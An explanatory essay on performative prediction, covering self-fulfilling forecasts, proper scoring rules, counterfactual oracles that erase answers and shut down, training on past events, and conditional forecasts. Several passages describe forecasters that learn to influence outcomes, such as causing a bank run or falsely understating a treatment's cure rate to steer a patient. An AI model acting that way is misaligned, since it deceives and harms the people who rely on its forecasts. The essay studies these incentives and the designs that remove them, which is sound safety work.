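*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts an earlier debate among economists about such cases. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that these effects made correct public forecasts impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied that a self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous. The graph of f can't start below the diagonal at p = 0 or end above it at p = 1, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal. The outbreak example has no self-consistent forecast only because f jumps at 0.5. If some families took precautions at 0.3 and others at 0.7, the curve would be smoother and might well cross the diagonal.

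When no single answer is self-consistent, a mixture of answers may nearly be. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea of a self-consistent model to mixtures of several models. If the system announced 0.49 for half of all such outbreaks and 0.5 for the other half, hospitals would be overwhelmed in half the cases, which is close to the average forecast of 0.495. But each town's forecast would be badly wrong, because its real risk would be either 0.9 or 0.1.

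### What an accuracy score rewards

The company might hope that rewarding accuracy will lead the system to a self-consistent answer where there is one. Suppose it scores forecasts by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. For an event with a fixed probability q, the expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is, so its best answer is p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. When the forecast influences the event, f(p) replaces q, and the forecaster can reduce its error by making the event more predictable.

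For the play, the expected error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only 0.20 at p = 0 and p = 1. The self-consistent answer, p = 0.5, therefore has the worst score. Announcing 0 is wrong, since the play still has a 20% chance of selling out, but it scores better because a play that will probably fail is easier to predict than one with an even chance.

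For the bank, announcing 0.05 and announcing 0.95 both have an expected error of 0.0475, so the score does not favor a quiet week over a run. If panic made a run 99% certain, announcing 0.99 would reduce the error to about 0.01, and a system that optimized only for accuracy would do best by causing the run. For the outbreak, announcing 0.5 scores best, with an expected error of 0.25. Announcing 0.49 is almost as good, at 0.258, but then the town does nothing and the hospital is probably overwhelmed.

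Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one answer is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f varies, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, scoring forecasts with a version of squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10.

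If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring answer as close as we like to the true probability. But these rules have to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

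### Stable and optimal answers

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible meanings of "the most accurate forecast". A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. For a single probability scored by squared error, the stable answers are the self-consistent ones. The play's stable answer is 0.5, and its optimal answers are 0 and 1.

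The stable and optimal forecasts are closer together when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. A numerical version of the example in *Performative Prediction* is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is about 0.64, and the optimal forecast is 0.75, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time.

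Developers often retrain a model on recent results. If the system starts by announcing 0 for plays like this one, a fifth of them sell out, so the next version announces 0.2. Later versions announce 0.32, then 0.392, and so on, approaching 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is well behaved enough and the model's influence is weak enough. The bank and the outbreak don't meet these conditions. For the bank, retraining leads to 0.05 from any starting point below 0.5 and to 0.95 from any other. For the outbreak, the forecast alternates between 0.9 and 0.1.

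The training method determines whether the system reaches a stable or an optimal answer. Suppose the system now announces 0.4 for such plays, and 44% of them sell out. Supervised learning treats these results as fixed data and raises the forecast towards 0.44. Reinforcement learning lowers the forecast, because the expected squared error is 0.248 at 0.4 and 0.242 at 0.3. So "minimize the squared error" doesn't define an objective until someone specifies whether the effects of the forecast count.

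Neither answer is always preferable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for stable points end up at the largest possible error, as happens with the play. The play's stable answer is also the only honest one, so its large error doesn't matter to a user who wants to know the odds. The opposite risk is that a system learns to gain from its own influence without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) reports that adding an outer training process, which adjusted how a learner learned, could lead learners to improve their performance by changing the data they would later see.

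Checking forecasts against results won't reveal that a stable forecast is self-fulfilling. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data collected under its forecasts can't show that another predictor would do better. If the system always announces a 0.95 probability of a run for banks like this one, then 95% of them suffer runs, and its record looks excellent. Someone has to withhold the forecast to find out what would have happened without it.

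### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. A user asks a question whose answer a program can check later, such as the price of a share in three months.
2. The oracle outputs an answer. Before anyone sees it, a random draw decides whether to erase it, with a small probability such as 1 in 100.
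3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, no person ever reads it. A program keeps a copy, waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, let F be the true value, o the oracle's answer, S a proper scoring rule and E the event of erasure. The reward is S(F, o) if E happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best with

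o = the expected value of F, given E.

This number doesn't depend on o, because nobody reads o when E happens. Once again, the output can't change the target. The company can therefore return to its original definition, that a good forecast matches what happens, but apply it only to cases in which no one sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company's profit was a fixed number if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction if people did. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, and investors who see the prediction push the profit up to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent prediction is 10.5. During training, the error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

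The table applies this to the earlier examples. It assumes that, without any forecast, the play has a 0.3 chance of selling out, the bank a 0.05 chance of a run, and the hospital a 0.9 chance of being overwhelmed.

| Question | Self-consistent answers | Answers with the lowest expected error | Counterfactual oracle's answer | Real chance once people read that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
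| Bank | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Outbreak | none | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Heitzig objects that such answers describe the wrong world. Someone who asks a question knows that she will read the answer, so she doesn't want to know what would happen if nobody read it. This objection is good for the play, where the producer reads 0.3 and the real chance is 0.38. It is much weaker for the outbreak, because the town needs to know the risk if it does nothing, which is 0.9. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point, that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

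The design also has practical drawbacks. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, ten thousand questions yield only about a hundred scored answers, and the users who asked those questions get no answer. The program must also be able to obtain the result even though nobody read the forecast. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment after the erasure, or the oracle learns nothing from that question.

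Erasing one answer may not remove the influence of others. If a user whose answer is erased asks a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will learn to predict a world in which she reads the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. But two companies that each run an oracle, with separate random draws, would have the same problem without knowing it.

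Asking the oracle successive questions creates a further difficulty. Suppose it publishes a forecast about the bank on Monday, and the draw erases its forecast on Tuesday. Tuesday's result still depends on what customers read on Monday. If training rewarded the oracle for the whole week, it could use Monday's answer to make Tuesday's result easier to predict. Giving the oracle no reward for published answers and shutting it down after each one removes that incentive, but customers will still have read Monday's forecast.

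The erasures could be imagined instead of real. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasure happens only in the world model the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a system to estimate probabilities on the assumption that its output has no influence. Users then get all their answers, but no real outcome shows whether the system is right about the imagined case. The 2025 paper warns that if the assumption contradicts everything in the training data, any probability could appear valid. Actually erasing a few outputs would provide a check on the system's estimates.

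### Questions from the past

Engineers can more easily get results that the forecast can't influence by using past events. A forecast the system makes today about a bank in 2019 can't cause a run on it that year, so engineers can score every answer without erasing any.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language model this way, using more than 2,100 questions with known results from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model could search the web but was supposed to see only pages published before a cutoff date for each question. The reward was based on squared error. Training improved the match between the model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies by 30 to 40%, and the model's searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt.

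The main danger is leakage, which occurs when the model's input includes information from after the cutoff. An article from Thursday may mention Wednesday's result in passing, and the model then scores well by reading the result instead of forecasting it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which tested models on 1,265 Polymarket questions, calls leakage common and describes several precautions against it.

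Even without leakage, training on the past has the same limitation as the counterfactual oracle. The outcomes occurred when nobody had read this model's forecasts, although people had read many others, including Polymarket's own odds. The tests therefore can't show how accurate the model would be if a million people acted on its answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) lists this among the risks of using language models as forecasters, particularly for markets.

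Published forecasts can influence later training, because the new data may include the forecasts themselves or their consequences. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this loop by training language models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. So predictions about AI can help make themselves true, but the experiment didn't test whether a model's published predictions affect its successors in this way. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that adding fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize such loops.

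*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanently separating a predictor's training from the effects of its published answers. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so those effects never reward it or change its weights. It may predict the effects, but training gives it no reason to prefer one to another. The paper offers a mathematical argument, not a working system, and leaves part of the data preparation unspecified.

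Separate software selects which of this predictor's answers to publish, and Heitzig points out that this software then makes the choice between several self-consistent answers. For the bank, choosing between 0.05 and 0.95 determines whether there will be a run. Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities by a rule that leaves nothing to choose. In simple cases where a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, the rule gives an interval from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent answer that repeated retraining would reach from there. For the play, this is 0.3 to 0.5. For the outbreak, if the town's reaction to any interval also leaves the risk between 0.1 and 0.9, the rule gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is correct but of little use to the town.

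### Forecasts with an "if"

The town would learn much more from two forecasts: a 0.9 chance of an overwhelmed hospital if the town takes no precautions, and a 0.1 chance if it takes them. Both remain correct after everyone has read them. The outbreak question had no self-consistent answer only because a single number had to cover both possibilities.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the exact requirement. The forecast must affect the event only through the condition after the "if", and that condition must not share hidden causes with the event. Precautions may well satisfy this in the outbreak case. For the bank, "if the government guarantees deposits" probably doesn't, because a frightening forecast can also make customers withdraw their money despite the guarantee.

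Scoring conditional forecasts for accuracy can still reward dishonesty. Suppose one treatment cures half of patients and another cures a quarter, and a patient takes whichever has the better forecast. If the system reports both rates truthfully, she takes the better treatment, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead claims that the better treatment cures only 20%, she takes the other one, whose result is easier to predict, and the error falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false claim, because she doesn't take the better treatment.

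One of several ways to remove this incentive is to make two predictors compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), each predictor receives its own score minus its rival's. Steering the patient towards the more predictable treatment makes the task easier for both, so neither gains an advantage. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to steer decisions, even where doing so would have made prediction easier.

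Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the result was, so that the score measures only the difference between forecast and reality. This requires at least two results for every treatment that patients take, which a hospital can collect but a company forecasting a single bank run can't. They also consider rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well the patient does, with a smaller reward for accuracy. The system then has a reason to recommend the treatment that cures more people, but the company first has to define what counts as doing well, and matching what happens is only part of the objective.
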